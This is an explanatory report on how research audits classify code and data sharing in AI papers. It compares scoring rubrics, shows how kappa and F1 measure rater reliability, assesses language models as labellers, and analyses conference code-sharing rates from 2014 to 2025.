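Privacy concerns are real but do not account for most refusals. When Tedersoo and colleagues asked 65 authors why they had declined, 29% said they had no time to search for the data, 28% said they had lost them, and 23% cited privacy or legal concerns. The team offered to accept anonymised data, but nobody took up the offer.

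For data that really can't be public, a controlled-access repository such as PhysioNet is much better than an email address, partly because the files stay available when the authors change jobs. Twelve of the authors who answered Gabelica could no longer reach their own data because they had left the institution or the project. Private arrangements also tend to be vague. An analysis of more than 12,000 medical studies, presented at the Peer Review Congress, found that most of those planning to share left the purposes and method of sharing to the principal investigator's discretion, with no supporting documents or timeframe.

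Sharing data through a repository can cost money. According to Gabelica's thesis, in 2021 the clinical-data platform Vivli charged $4,000 per academic study for long-term hosting, or $9,500 with an independent panel to review requests. Offering data by email avoids these fees, which may be one reason researchers choose it.

A single "not shared" label is accurate for both arrangements if the audit only checks whether any reader can get the data now. It is unfair if the audit is meant to judge the authors, since it gives those who deposited their data under published rules the same mark as those who ignore requests. Ten authors in Gabelica's study directed the team to a web portal where it could apply for the data. The team did not apply, because in its experience such applications were slow and usually failed, and it counted all ten as not sharing. If every application had succeeded, the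 share of authors who delivered would have risen only from 6.8% to 7.4%. The choice of label could matter far more in a field that relies on hospital records.

The team's reluctance is also a reason for auditors not to be too generous, since every application made through a portal with published conditions may still be rejected. Before recording "controlled access", an auditor should check that somebody other than the authors decides on applications and, if possible, that an outside researcher has obtained the data.

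## How do graded rubrics turn these judgments into scores?

After labelling a paper's code and data, many auditors convert the labels into a number so that they can compare papers, fields or years. They use a rubric, a written set of criteria and score levels that raters apply to every paper. Rubrics differ a great deal in what they reward, which is easiest to see by grading one paper with several of them.

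An invented but typical paper proposes a new classifier and tests it on a well-known public benchmark, which it cites. The researchers remove the records with missing values and split the rest at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. They give no random seed (the number that makes a program repeat the same random choices), so nobody else can draw the same split. The paper is clearly written and includes pseudocode (the algorithm set out as structured steps), all the hyperparameters, the graphics processor model and the software versions. It ends by offering the code on reasonable request.

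### Seven yes-or-no questions

Coakley and colleagues record seven yes-or-no variables for each paper: open code, open datasets, dataset splits, pseudocode, hardware, software versions and experiment setup. They started from a longer list in an older audit and dropped any variable that their language model could not identify reliably, or for which one answer was too rare to test. The dropped variables include experiment code and links to result files. Only 12 of the 325 hand-labelled papers had links to result files. The rubric therefore leaves out some of the artifacts that authors share least often.

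To get a yes for open code, a paper must give access to its own implementation. The answer for open datasets is yes if the paper does any of the following:

- uses a well-known public dataset, such as MNIST or ImageNet;
- gives a web address, a permanent identifier or the name of a repository for the data;
- cites a publication that contains the dataset, with authors and year;
- puts the data in the supplementary material and names the files.

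The answer is no if the data are private or available only on request, if the paper refers to "publicly available data" without giving a source, or if it names a dataset without a citation or link. A paper that mentions MNIST without citing it therefore fits one item on each list.

The criterion for code is stricter than the one for data. A paper gets no credit for code by linking to someone else's software, but it gets credit for data if it names someone else's dataset. If the data rule applied to code, every paper that used PyTorch, a free public library for building neural networks, would count as having open code.

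There is a reasonable case for the data rule, since a reader who wants to repeat an experiment needs the data, whoever released them, and anyone can download MNIST. Coakley and colleagues accurately define the variable as the use of open datasets. But they then combine it with open code and describe the resulting papers as "sharing both code and data", when many of those authors shared code and used data that other people had shared.

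The rule for splits is also generous. A paper passes if it gives exact percentages, the number of records in each part, a citation to a predefined split, the setup for cross-validation (testing on each part of the data in turn), or the names of files that list the records. A paper that reports only "80/20" gets the same score as one that provides a complete list of record identifiers, although only the list lets a reader see which records were in the test set.

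The invented paper scores six out of seven, with a no only for code. The written rule for splits gives it a yes, but in practice the model might give it a no, because it tended to reject papers that used no validation set. That tendency caused most of the model's errors on the splits question.

The paper has open data but no open code, so it is data-only, but it still adds to the team's estimate of how many AI papers are reproducible. If the authors had instead released all their code but been unable to publish their hospital records, the paper would have added nothing to the estimate, because the team had no success rate for private data.

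### Twenty-seven indicators

For their audit of software defect prediction, Destefanis and colleagues adapted an instrument that González-Barahona and Robles, in *On the reproducibility of empirical software engineering studies*, designed for research on data from software repositories. Twenty-five of the 27 indicators come from putting five questions to each of five elements: the raw data, the extraction method, the processed dataset, the analysis method and the results dataset. For each one, the raters judge:

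- **Identification:** is it clear where to get it?
- **Description:** is the published information detailed enough?
- **Availability:** can a researcher easily obtain it?
- **Persistence:** is it likely to remain available?
- **Flexibility:** how easily can someone adapt it to a new environment?

The last two indicators are whether the paper identifies all of the study's parameters and whether it describes them along with their settings. Each yes is worth one point, and the total divided by 27 gives a score between 0 and 1. Destefanis and colleagues flag any paper below 0.5 as having low reproducibility.

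A rubric should include a separate question about whether links to code and data still work. The team found at least one broken link in 24 of the 67 papers that had links, and the anonymous repositories that expired while Chen was collecting artifacts would also have failed this question.

The invented paper gets all five points for raw data, assuming the benchmark has a single fixed release. A generous rater would add one point each for its descriptions of the filtering, the processed data and the analysis, and two for the parameters. Nothing else is public, so the total is 10 out of 27, or 0.37. The paper falls below the cut-off, mainly because so many of the questions concern whether a reader can get the files. No indicator covers the split on its own, so a rater who noticed the missing seed could only deduct a point under the description of the analysis, and might not.

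Giving every question the same weight still weights the artifacts unequally. The analysis method accounts for five of the 27 points, or 19% of the score. Adding up the variables that Coakley and colleagues use would give open code one of seven points, or 14%. Neither percentage is based on evidence about how much code matters.

### Levels and weights

Leščinskaitė, Paulavičius and Filatovas (2026), in *A MCDM-Based Framework for Quantifying Reproducibility Readiness in Machine Learning Research*, wanted to give credit for partial sharing. They graded 139 papers on machine learning in computer security, using seven criteria with several levels each. Their goal is to measure how ready a paper is for someone to obtain identical results with the original code and data. (They call this "R1", after Gundersen's strictest degree of reproducibility, and it has nothing to do with his description-only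 type R1.)

They put the criteria on one scale by dividing each criterion's level by the highest level possible for that criterion. The table shows their rubric applied to the invented paper.

| Criterion | Levels | Paper's level | Scaled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0 unavailable, 1 sensitive, 2 partial or on request, 3 public | 3 | 1 |
| Code | 0 not public, 1 partial or incomplete, 2 public and sufficiently complete | 0 | 0 |
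| README (usage instructions) | 0 none, 1 incomplete, 2 sufficient to run the work | 0 | 0 |
| Trained model | 0 not provided, 1 provided | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperparameters | 0 not described, 1 partly, 2 fully | 2 | 1 |
| Training, preprocessing and splits | 0 not described, 1 partly, 2 fully | 1 | 0.5 |
| Readability | 0 unclear, 1 partly clear, 2 clear | 2 | 1 |

The simplest way to combine the values is a weighted sum, S = w₁x₁ + … + w₇x₇, where each x is a scaled value, each w is its weight and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the invented paper scores 3.5 ÷ 7 = 0.50. Leščinskaitė and colleagues treat 0.5 as the dividing line between papers they expect to be reproducible and the rest, so the invented paper is on that line. If the rater had overlooked the missing seed and marked the training description as complete, the score would have been 0.57.

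The second method, TOPSIS, measures a paper's distance from an ideal paper with 1 on every criterion and from a worst paper with 0 on every criterion. The distances are D⁺ = √(Σ w(1 − x)²) and D⁻ = √(Σ wx²), and the score is D⁻ ÷ (D⁺ + D⁻). For the invented paper, both distances are √(3.25 ÷ 7), so it again gets 0.50.

Leščinskaitė and colleagues report that the two methods sorted the 139 papers identically. This was inevitable with a dividing line of 0.5. A TOPSIS score is at least 0.5 exactly when D⁻ is at least as large as D⁺. Since x² − (1 − x)² = 2x − 1, that happens exactly when the weighted sum is at least 0.5, whatever the weights are. The agreement is therefore no evidence that either method is right.

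For users who don't want equal weights, the team suggests the analytic hierarchy process. The user compares the criteria two at a time on a scale from 1 to 9, for example rating code three times as important as readability. The method converts these comparisons into weights and checks whether the comparisons are consistent with one another. The team tried this on ten papers with three sets of priorities: equal weights, an emphasis on data and code, and an emphasis on reporting.

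The choice of weights can change a score a lot. If code gets a weight of 0.4 and the other six criteria get 0.1 each, the invented paper scores 0.35. If hyperparameters, training description and readability get 0.25 each and the other four share the rest equally, it scores 0.69. The team also varied each weight at random by up to 20%, 500 times per set of priorities. This tests the effect of small changes, but two users who disagree about what a score is for could choose weights that differ by much more.

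Unlike most rubric designers, Leščinskaitė and colleagues compared their scores with an outcome, using an earlier study's labels of each paper as reproducible or not. Of the 65 papers that their rubric predicted to be reproducible, 26 (40%) had the reproducible label, compared with 11 of the other 74 (15%). The score is therefore somewhat informative, but the rubric classified only 64% of the papers correctly, and labelling every paper irreproducible would have been correct for 73%. The team also chose the 0.5 cutoff by trying different values on these same papers, which probably makes the rubric look more accurate than it is.

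### Tiers and badges

Salunkhe and colleagues do not add anything up. They sort papers into tiers by how much of the result someone would have to rebuild:

- **Run:** the authors released code, data and weights, so a reader only has to execute or evaluate them.
- **Retrain:** the weights are missing, so the reader has to train the model first.
- **Reimplement:** the code is missing, so the reader has to write the program from the paper's description. The data are still public.

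A paper is "blocked" and gets no tier if nobody can access its required files. Anything that requires a permission request counts as unavailable, so the invented paper belongs in Reimplement. Good writing and a full list of hyperparameters do not move it to a higher tier. The tiers also seem to reflect real difficulty, since all four AI agents the team tested scored lowest on Reimplement papers. But the tiers are coarse, because Reimplement covers both papers that describe the method precisely and papers that leave half of it to guesswork.

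ACM's badges differ from other scales because reviewers award them after examining files that authors submit. One kind of badge shows that the reviewers found the artifacts functional or, at a higher level, reusable. Another shows that the artifacts are in a public archive, and a third shows that a separate team has reproduced or replicated the results. A paper can have one kind without the others. The invented paper would get none, because its authors have nothing to submit. A missing badge is weak evidence about other papers, though, because authors usually choose whether to apply.

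None of these schemes directly measures what the invented paper itself contributed. A strict test would count only the paper's own artifacts that any reader can get now. Apart from the raw data, an experiment has six steps for which a paper could release something: selection, preprocessing, the split, training, model selection and scoring. The invented paper has nothing for any of them.

| Rubric | Result for the invented paper |
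|---|---|
| Coakley and colleagues | 6 of 7 variables; data-only paper |
| Destefanis and colleagues | 10 of 27 indicators (0.37); low reproducibility |
| Leščinskaitė and colleagues, equal weights | 0.50; on the dividing line |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Reimplement |
| ACM badges | None |
| Strict count of the paper's own artifacts | 0 of 6 |

### What a total hides

Totals make it easy to compare groups of papers, but a single paper's total is much harder to interpret. Destefanis and colleagues found a median score of 0.56 for journal papers and 0.43 for conference papers, a gap of about three and a half indicators. That gap would probably remain if the weights changed somewhat. The team calls equal weighting a simplifying assumption and advises caution about small differences.

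Under a graded rubric, authors can make up for missing code with details that take a minute to write. A second invented paper might be published with its filtering script, split files, training code and settings, and name the split files in the text. It has no pseudocode, doesn't mention hardware or software versions, and gives its hyperparameters only in the code. This paper gets three out of seven on the variables of Coakley and colleagues, half the score of the first invented paper, although it would be far easier to reproduce.

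Coakley and colleagues report how many of the seven variables papers document, and also report each variable separately. They defend the count by arguing that every documented variable removes one barrier, so papers with higher counts should on average be easier to reproduce. This seems right, but some barriers are harder to overcome than others. Someone who doesn't know which graphics processor the authors used may get a slightly different score, while someone without the code may need weeks to write it.

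The count can also rise for reasons that have little to do with sharing. After NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2019, the share of papers naming their hardware grew by 7.6 percentage points a year, faster than any other variable, while the share with open code grew by 5.8 points.

Destefanis and colleagues found no link to code in 82 of the 101 papers on defect prediction, yet only 42 of the 101 scored below the 0.5 cut-off. At least 40 papers therefore reached the cut-off without linking to their code. One likely reason is that the analysis indicators cover "methodology/tools" and do not require the authors to have made the tools. A paper that ran a standard public program on a public collection of ready-processed data could earn all 15 points for raw data, processed data and analysis, a score of 0.56, even if its authors released nothing.

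Leščinskaitė and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their weighted sum. They write that it treats the criteria as independent, although missing code or data can make reproduction impossible no matter how good the rest is. With their equal weights, a paper with no accessible data and full marks on everything else scores 0.86, well above the dividing line.

Partial releases cause a related problem, since a yes-or-no scheme scores them as complete. The audit *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) allows half credit, scoring every item 0, 0.5 or 1. This is better than full credit, but 0.5 could mean a repository that lacks only the code for rival methods or one that doesn't run at all. The rater in that audit also justified each score in a sentence and cited where in the paper or repository the evidence was, so readers can check what a particular 0.5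 means.

Finally, rubric designers have to choose how many points separate two levels. Leščinskaitė and colleagues say openly that they treat all the steps on a criterion as equal. Their rubric gives 2 points out of 3 to data offered on request and 1 to data labelled sensitive. A hospital database with published access rules could therefore score half as much as an author's promise to answer emails, even though most authors in the largest test of such promises never replied.

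Researchers who grade papers on geographic information science ran into the same difficulty. *Reproducibility assessment* proposed criteria for grading conference papers with numeric levels, which the researchers later replaced with letters. *Assessment Criteria* explains that the levels were only a ranking, and that the effort and benefit of moving up one level differ greatly from step to step. Letters such as U for undocumented and D for documented still rank papers, but readers are less likely to average them.

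### Minimum conditions or separate items

A minimum condition is a requirement that a paper must meet before anything else counts. Gundersen's types and the tiers of Salunkhe and colleagues both work this way, since more description cannot turn a data-only paper into a code-and-data paper. Multiplying the scaled values has a similar effect in a numeric score, because a zero for code makes the whole score zero.

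Minimum conditions can easily be too strict. If Leščinskaitė and colleagues had multiplied the item scores in their rubric, a paper with complete code and data but no trained model would also have scored zero, although a reader could train the model again. Auditors have to decide which items are essential, and, as with evaluation-only code, the answer depends on the paper's claim. Minimum conditions also discard information, because a paper that lacks only its code gets the same score as one that lacks nearly everything.

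An audit can instead report each item separately. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) records whether a paper links to code and, as a separate item, whether the link works and leads to code. Readers can then see how many papers fail at each point, which a single "code available" figure would not show.

Hille, Stubbemann and Hanika (2024, *Reproducibility and Geometric Intrinsic Dimensionality*) go further, with a long list of questions about each paper's data, software and results. They word every question so that a "no" is good for reproducibility. For data, they ask whether the version is unspecified, the data are available only on request, the preprocessing is incompletely described or the splits are unclear. For splits, they expect authors to supply files or a deterministic procedure that reproduces the allocation of records. The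 invented paper's unseeded 80/20 split would fail this question, although the sentence describing it earns a "yes" from Coakley and colleagues.

The 27 indicators can serve the same purpose if they are not added up. González-Barahona and Robles present their elements and attributes as a way to understand which kind of reproduction a study allows. For the invented paper, the indicators would show full marks for raw data and almost none for the processed data and analysis. A reader could then tell that a fresh implementation is possible but a rerun is not, which the score of 0.37 does not show.

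Separate items can also resolve the asymmetry between code and data. Salunkhe and colleagues record whether the authors released datasets and, separately, whether the experiments need only standard public benchmarks. The invented paper would get "no" for the first and "yes" for the second, so readers could not mistake its benchmark reuse for data sharing.

Long lists take time, however. Hille and colleagues considered about 100 papers and studied six in depth. That depth would be impractical in an audit of thousands. A shorter record would probably be enough for most purposes. For the invented paper, it could read: code on request; data from a public benchmark released by others; processed data not shared; split given only as percentages; weights not shared.

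## How reliable are the classifications?

An audit's labels are only useful if another rater reading the same papers would mostly give the same labels. To check this, auditors have two raters label some papers independently and measure how often they agree.

### Two raters and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two people read the same 100 papers and answer yes or no to whether each paper shares its own code:

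| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: yes** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Rater A: no** | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| **Total** | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Rater A and rater B agree on 85 of the 100 papers, so their observed agreement is 0.85. Some of that agreement could be due to chance. Rater A says yes to 50% of the papers and rater B says yes to 45%. If they answered at random at those rates, both would say yes to 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 of the papers and both would say no to 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275, so they would agree on 0.50 of the papers by chance.

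Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. With pₒ as the observed agreement and pₑ as the agreement expected by chance, the formula is:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Many audits describe the result with Landis and Koch's scale, a convention that labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The agreement in the example is "substantial", but rater A would report that 50% of papers share code and rater B 45%.

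Kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree, if one answer is rare. For *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models*, two people independently labelled the same 96 papers. They agreed on 93% of them about whether the authors shared a data repository, but kappa was only 0.33. The published percentages imply that one rater answered yes for eight papers and the other for three, and that they both answered yes for two. Most of their agreement was on papers that both labelled as having no repository.

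*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, uses the Brennan–Prediger kappa because Cohen's kappa works poorly when one answer dominates. The Brennan–Prediger version assumes that a random rater picks every answer equally often, so chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is always 0.50. For the 96 transportation papers, this gives (0.927 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.85, compared with 0.33 for Cohen's kappa. The lower figure is the better warning for an audit that estimates how many papers share data, since one rater found that 8% did and the other found 3%. Publishing the four counts, as in the table above, would let readers calculate either figure.

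Graded rubrics need another adjustment, because a disagreement between 0 and 2 is worse than one between 0 and 1. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) scores papers 0, 1 or 2 on eight principles and measures agreement with a weighted kappa that counts the larger disagreement four times as heavily. When two coders disagree, the paper receives the lower score unless there is explicit evidence for the higher one. This makes the final labels more consistent but also lowers the scores.

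### Which questions raters agree on

Raters seem to agree more about code than about data. In the transportation audit, the two raters had a kappa of 0.75 for code. One found eight papers with code, and the other found five of those eight.

The team attributes the weaker agreement on data repositories to ambiguity in the definitions. A repository counted only if the paper's authors had created it, but it could hold data that other people had collected, such as a processed version of the public traffic dataset NGSIM. Raters therefore had to decide whether the data were the paper's own, which is harder than noticing a link. They agreed better (0.67) on whether a paper cited or linked to a public dataset, partly because such papers were more common.

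Agreement can fall much further when the question calls for expert judgement. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026) used two language models to code papers on using machine learning to find the best layout of material in a structure. Their kappa was 0.35 on whether a speed comparison matched the quality of the results, and 0.28 on whether the rival method was efficient. The audit's main count depends on both rules. The team then tried models from another company, but agreement on the quality rule stayed between 0.16 and 0.35 for every pair.

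High agreement between two models would not show that their classifications are correct, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. A comparison with human ratings is more informative. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) compared an automated system with human ratings on a reproducibility checklist and found a kappa of 0.67. According to the paper, "not reported" and "not applicable" are inherently hard to tell apart.

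### Language models as raters

Coakley and colleagues developed their prompts on the 400 papers that people had labelled for the older audit. For each question, they wrote instructions with examples, ran the model and compared its answers with the human labels. They then studied the mistakes and revised the instructions, repeating the process until the scores stopped improving.

Requiring the model to supply quotations helped the team see why it made mistakes and makes invented answers easier to detect. A quotation only proves that the sentence is in the paper, not that the files exist.

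The team scored the model with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's yes answers that are right) and recall (the share of true yeses that it finds): F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). They kept only questions with an F1 of at least 75%, so they dropped one on whether a paper explicitly lists its contributions, which had an F1 of 74.9%.

These scores could be too high, because the team had adjusted the prompts to fit the same 400 papers. It therefore drew 160 papers at random from the full collection and labelled them by hand. The last two columns below are calculated from this check's published precision and recall.

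| Question | F1, tuning papers | F1, 160 papers | Yes by hand | Yes by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open code | 81.8% | 92.9% | 74 | 81 |
| Open datasets | 81.2% | 96.3% | 119 | 124 |
| Dataset splits | 83.4% | 81.5% | 55 | 53 |
| Pseudocode | 90.4% | 94.0% | 70 | 79 |
| Hardware | 86.8% | 96.4% | 55 | 57 |
| Software versions | 78.3% | 81.3% | 14 | 18 |
| Experiment setup | 78.8% | 86.2% | 101 | 131 |

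Most scores rose on the new papers, perhaps because the tuning papers came from only two conferences between 2013 and 2016. For open code, the counts give a kappa of 0.86, higher than the two people reached in the transportation audit.

However, F1 doesn't show whether the total is right. The model gave more yes labels than the human labeller on six of the seven questions. For open code, the excess is seven papers, or about four percentage points. For experiment setup, it is 30 papers, or 19 points, even though F1 is 86%. The splits question has a lower F1 but an almost correct total, because the 11 papers the model missed nearly offset the nine it wrongly credited. The model's splits labels are therefore reasonable for counting papers but poor for judging individual papers.

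Running a model several times shows whether it is consistent, but not whether it is correct. In five runs on the tuning papers, the model gave the same answer about open code every time for over 95% of papers, compared with 74% for experiment setup. The transportation team ran its model ten times and got nearly identical results, but its answers about data repositories agreed only weakly with people's answers each time.

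That team's statement that its model agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other holds for code but not for citing public datasets. For code, the model's kappa was 0.93 with one person and 0.82 with the other. For citing public datasets, it was 0.41 and 0.49, compared with 0.67 between the two people.

Human labels contain mistakes too. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find code links in medical papers on predicting diagnoses or outcomes. To test it, two annotators labelled 500 randomly chosen articles and resolved disagreements by discussion. They recorded 39 references to code. The model recovered 36 of these, gave a different link for one and found nothing for two. It also flagged code in four articles where the annotators recorded none.

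The team then rechecked all seven discrepancies:

- The two links that the model had "missed" led to a web application and a government dataset, and neither was a code repository.
- The "different" link was another address for the same repository.
- In three of the four extra articles, the authors had provided code in the supplementary material, and the annotators had overlooked it.
- The fourth had a repository of trained models without the analysis code, which could reasonably count either way.

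The published accuracy of 92.3% (36 out of 39) is therefore probably too low. But rechecking only the disagreements misses any cases where the model and the annotators made the same mistake, and people who see the model's answer before rechecking a label may be inclined to accept that answer.

Hicsonmez and colleagues give less evidence that their model is accurate. They adjusted its prompts until its results matched a human analysis of 100 papers, and report only marginal remaining errors, with a slight tendency to overcount code and weights. They lacked the resources to label a larger set, and a near-perfect match on the papers used for tuning is weak evidence of accuracy on the other 55,000.

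Models can also rely too readily on authors' claims. In the bachelor's thesis *Analysis of Results in the ML Research Field*, Opritoiu (2026) gave a model ten papers whose conference checklists falsely claimed a working link to a repository. In eight cases, the model took its evidence from the checklist. Telling it in capital letters not to rely on the authors' answers did not stop this, but deleting the checklist from the file did. The test was small, but Coakley and colleagues' model made the same kind of mistake when it accepted a ticked box as proof of open code.

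In the thesis, the model was also better at finding facts than at judging them. On 76 NeurIPS papers, it was right about experimental settings 96% of the time and about open access 79% of the time, but its grade for overall reproducibility (strong, partial or weak) matched the human grade for only 59% of the papers.

### Errors that no reader of the text can catch

Two raters can agree perfectly that a paper links to its code and both be wrong, because the link is dead. Kappa and F1 do not detect errors of this kind if everyone works from the same text. Most of these errors have a predictable direction:

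| What happens | Effect on the count of papers with code | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The link is dead or private, or the repository is empty | Too high | Open the link |
| The link leads to someone else's code | Too high | Compare the files with the paper |
| The authors release code after publication, or never mention it | Too low | Search for the title and authors |
| The code is in a supplement that the rater does not open | Too low, unless the text mentions it | Open the supplement |

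Almost 10% of the links that Sounack and colleagues checked were dead or empty. They extracted 447 links, 27 of them to sites that their tool could not handle. Of the other 420, 38 did not lead to a repository that the tool could open, typically because it was private, the address was malformed or the link went to a user's profile. Two more led to repositories with no source code. Mukhtar and colleagues found a similar rate in software fault prediction, five out of 41.

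Hicsonmez and colleagues lost far more. For NeurIPS 2023, their model found a likely code link in 2,335 papers. They could download 1,855 of the repositories, and only 1,491 of those contained training or test code. Some had only a short README file. The 36% loss overstates the problem of dead links because the model sometimes chose a link to a tool that the paper only mentioned. This probably happened often for NeurIPS 2025, where the model found a code link in 5,066 of 5,287 papers and 2,067 downloads failed.

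Links also stop working over time, as those to anonymous repositories did during Chen's audit. An auditor who opens every link today will undercount what authors shared ten years ago, which makes the growth in sharing look steeper than it was. Counting mentions, as Coakley and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

Late releases may account for part of the drop in sharing that Hicsonmez and colleagues report for 2025. They collected their citation counts in January 2026, about a month after NeurIPS 2025. If they downloaded the repositories at around the same time, some authors may not have uploaded their code yet. They also note that it is easy to find "code coming soon" pages that are at least a year old, so late uploads would not erase the whole drop.

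Supplements can cause both undercounting and overcounting. Coakley and colleagues' model missed code that authors had attached without mentioning it, but it also counted supplements that nobody had opened. Sounack and colleagues similarly counted 75 articles described as having code in an appendix or supplement, and 27 with links they could not check. Together, these make up 102 of their 482 code-sharing articles, or 21%. They included these articles to avoid undercounting and acknowledge that they could not verify the code.

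Automated raters add errors when a repository is too large for them. The system in *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* could not process 13 of 168 papers because their repositories had too many files for the model's input limit. A count of papers that shared material would be too low if it left out these 13, since all of them did.

Some of these errors cancel out, but an auditor has to measure them to know how many. One way is to take a random sample of papers, open every link and search for code wherever there is no link. Suppose 60% of the papers in an audit mention code, 10% of the sampled links fail, and the search finds code for 5% of the papers without a link. The corrected share of papers with available code would be 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.56. This is probably slightly low, because a search can miss code that exists.

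## How often do papers share their own code and data?

Most papers at the leading AI conferences now come with code, and ten years ago few did. Coakley and colleagues put the share of empirical papers with open code at 13% in 2014 and 69% in 2024, across the AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS conferences. Open datasets started from a much higher level and rose from 68% to 91%. Combining the two answers sorts the papers into four groups (the 57%, 2% and 5% come from subtracting the published figures):

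| | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open code and open datasets | 11% | 64% |
| Open datasets, no open code | 57% | 27% |
| Open code, no open datasets | 2% | 5% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |

In 2014, more than half of the papers used publicly available data but did not share their code. By 2024 that proportion had halved to 27%, but the literature had grown so much that this was still about 3,000 papers that year. Coakley and colleagues see these papers as the easiest to improve, because the privacy concerns that keep some data closed rarely apply to code.

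Because citing a well-known benchmark is enough to meet the data criterion, 91% of papers meet it. Requiring open data as well as open code therefore lowers the rate only from 69% to 64%, so the 64% mostly reflects code sharing. Coakley and colleagues did not record who had released each dataset, so their figures cannot be used to work out how many papers shared their own data.

Since 2018, papers with at least one author from industry have tended to document more of the seven variables than purely academic papers. The exception is open code, which academic papers shared at a higher rate at all five conferences in 2024.

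### The effect of checklists

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, AAAI and IJCAI in 2021, and ICML in 2023. ICLR has only invited authors to add an optional statement, since 2022. For each variable at each conference, Coakley and colleagues fitted separate straight lines to the years before and after the conference introduced its checklist or statement. The later slope was steeper in 15 of the 35 comparisons. About 17 or 18 would be expected by chance, and at least 23 were needed for statistical significance.

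The share of papers with open code was already rising before the checklists, and there is no sign that they accelerated it. Growth sped up only at IJCAI, from 4.8 to 5.2 percentage points a year. It stayed almost the same at AAAI and NeurIPS, slowed from 5.7 to 1.4 points at ICML, and stopped at ICLR.

The test could miss a real effect. If a checklist produced a single jump in its first year and the rate then levelled off, the later slope would be flatter and the comparison would count against the checklist. ICML has only two years of data after its checklist, so its later slope is the difference between two points. The pass rate for open datasets could hardly keep rising by 3.5 points a year, as it had before, when about nine papers in ten already passed. Nine of the 35 comparisons concern items that the conference's guidelines did not cover, but excluding them changes little. The slope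 rose in 12 of the other 26 comparisons and in three of these nine.

NeurIPS has the longest record with a checklist. Of the seven items measured there, the share of papers providing pseudocode, splits, hardware, software and setup began to grow faster, and all five are described in the paper itself. Growth in the share of papers naming their hardware, for example, went from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points a year. Growth did not speed up for open code or open datasets. Naming a graphics card takes one sentence, while preparing a repository can take days, so a checklist may well lead authors to describe more of their work without releasing more code or data. The hardware result is ambiguous, because growth in naming hardware also sped up at ICLR, whose optional statement doesn't cover hardware.

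### Opening the repositories

Hicsonmez and colleagues are less optimistic about recent years. They examined 55,377 papers from 2021 to 2025 at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the two computer-vision conferences CVPR and ICCV, and counted code only if they could download the repository. By this stricter measure, the share of papers with training or test code rose from 39% in 2021 to 49% in 2024, then fell to 47% in 2025 (8,432 of 17,908). About one in five papers from 2025 had trained weights available.

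Their counts only partly support their claim that code sharing declined markedly at all five conferences in 2025. The percentages below are those counts divided by the number of papers they downloaded. The "previous" edition is 2024, or 2023 for ICCV, which takes place every two years.

| Conference | Training or test code, 2021 | Training or test code, previous | Training or test code, 2025 | Training code, previous | Training code, 2025 |
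|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 39% | 46% | 44% | 43% | 39% |
| ICCV | 42% | 48% | 41% | 46% | 35% |
| ICLR | 48% | 53% | 53% | 49% | 47% |
| ICML | 31% | 44% | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| NeurIPS | 38% | 51% | 49% | 47% | 36% |

The share of papers with any code fell clearly only at ICCV. It fell by about two points at CVPR and NeurIPS and did not change at ICLR or ICML. But the share with training code fell at all five conferences, by about 11 points at both ICCV and NeurIPS. More authors seem to be releasing a finished model's test code without the code that trained it. Excluding NeurIPS, the share of papers with only test code rose from 3% to 6%.

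The NeurIPS count for 2025 may be wrong. Hicsonmez and colleagues list 1,927 papers with training code, 2,079 with test code and 2,608 with at least one of the two, which implies that 529 had training code but no test code. At each of the other four conferences that year, the number was between 34 and 130. A misprint in the 2,608 would explain the difference, and would mean that the fall at NeurIPS was much larger than two points.

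Late uploads could explain the fall in training code, which was steepest at ICCV (October 2025) and NeurIPS (December 2025). Authors at those two conferences had the least time to upload before the audit.

Finding the right link in NeurIPS papers also became harder. The number of NeurIPS papers in which the team found no web address fell from 684 in 2023 to two in 2024, probably because the published papers now include the conference checklist, which contains web addresses of its own. These extra links would help to explain the many failed downloads at NeurIPS in 2025.

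### Why the two conference audits disagree

Coakley and colleagues covered papers only up to 2024, so they could not have seen a fall in 2025. The two audits also disagree about 2024. Coakley and colleagues report open code for 69% of papers, while Hicsonmez and colleagues found code for 49% of papers at the three conferences that both teams cover (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS).

The choice of conferences cannot explain all of this. The three shared conferences published about 74% of the 2024 papers in Coakley and colleagues' collection. Even if every paper at the other two, AAAI and IJCAI, had linked to code, about 58% of the papers at the three shared conferences would also have had to do so for the total to reach 69%.

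Most of the remaining difference probably comes from what each team counted, since one credits authors' statements and the other needs a repository with code in it. Hicsonmez and colleagues' 2024 figures for the three shared conferences show how many papers drop out on the way:

| Stage | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers downloaded | 8,908 | 100% |
| Model found a likely code link | 7,482 | 84% |
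| Repository downloaded | 5,564 | 62% |
| Repository held training or test code | 4,405 | 49% |

The denominators differ too. Coakley and colleagues leave out theoretical papers, which were 6% of the total in 2024, while Hicsonmez and colleagues keep them. Leaving them out would raise Hicsonmez and colleagues' 49% to at most 53%. Coakley and colleagues' model also overcounts by about four points, which explains a little more of the gap.

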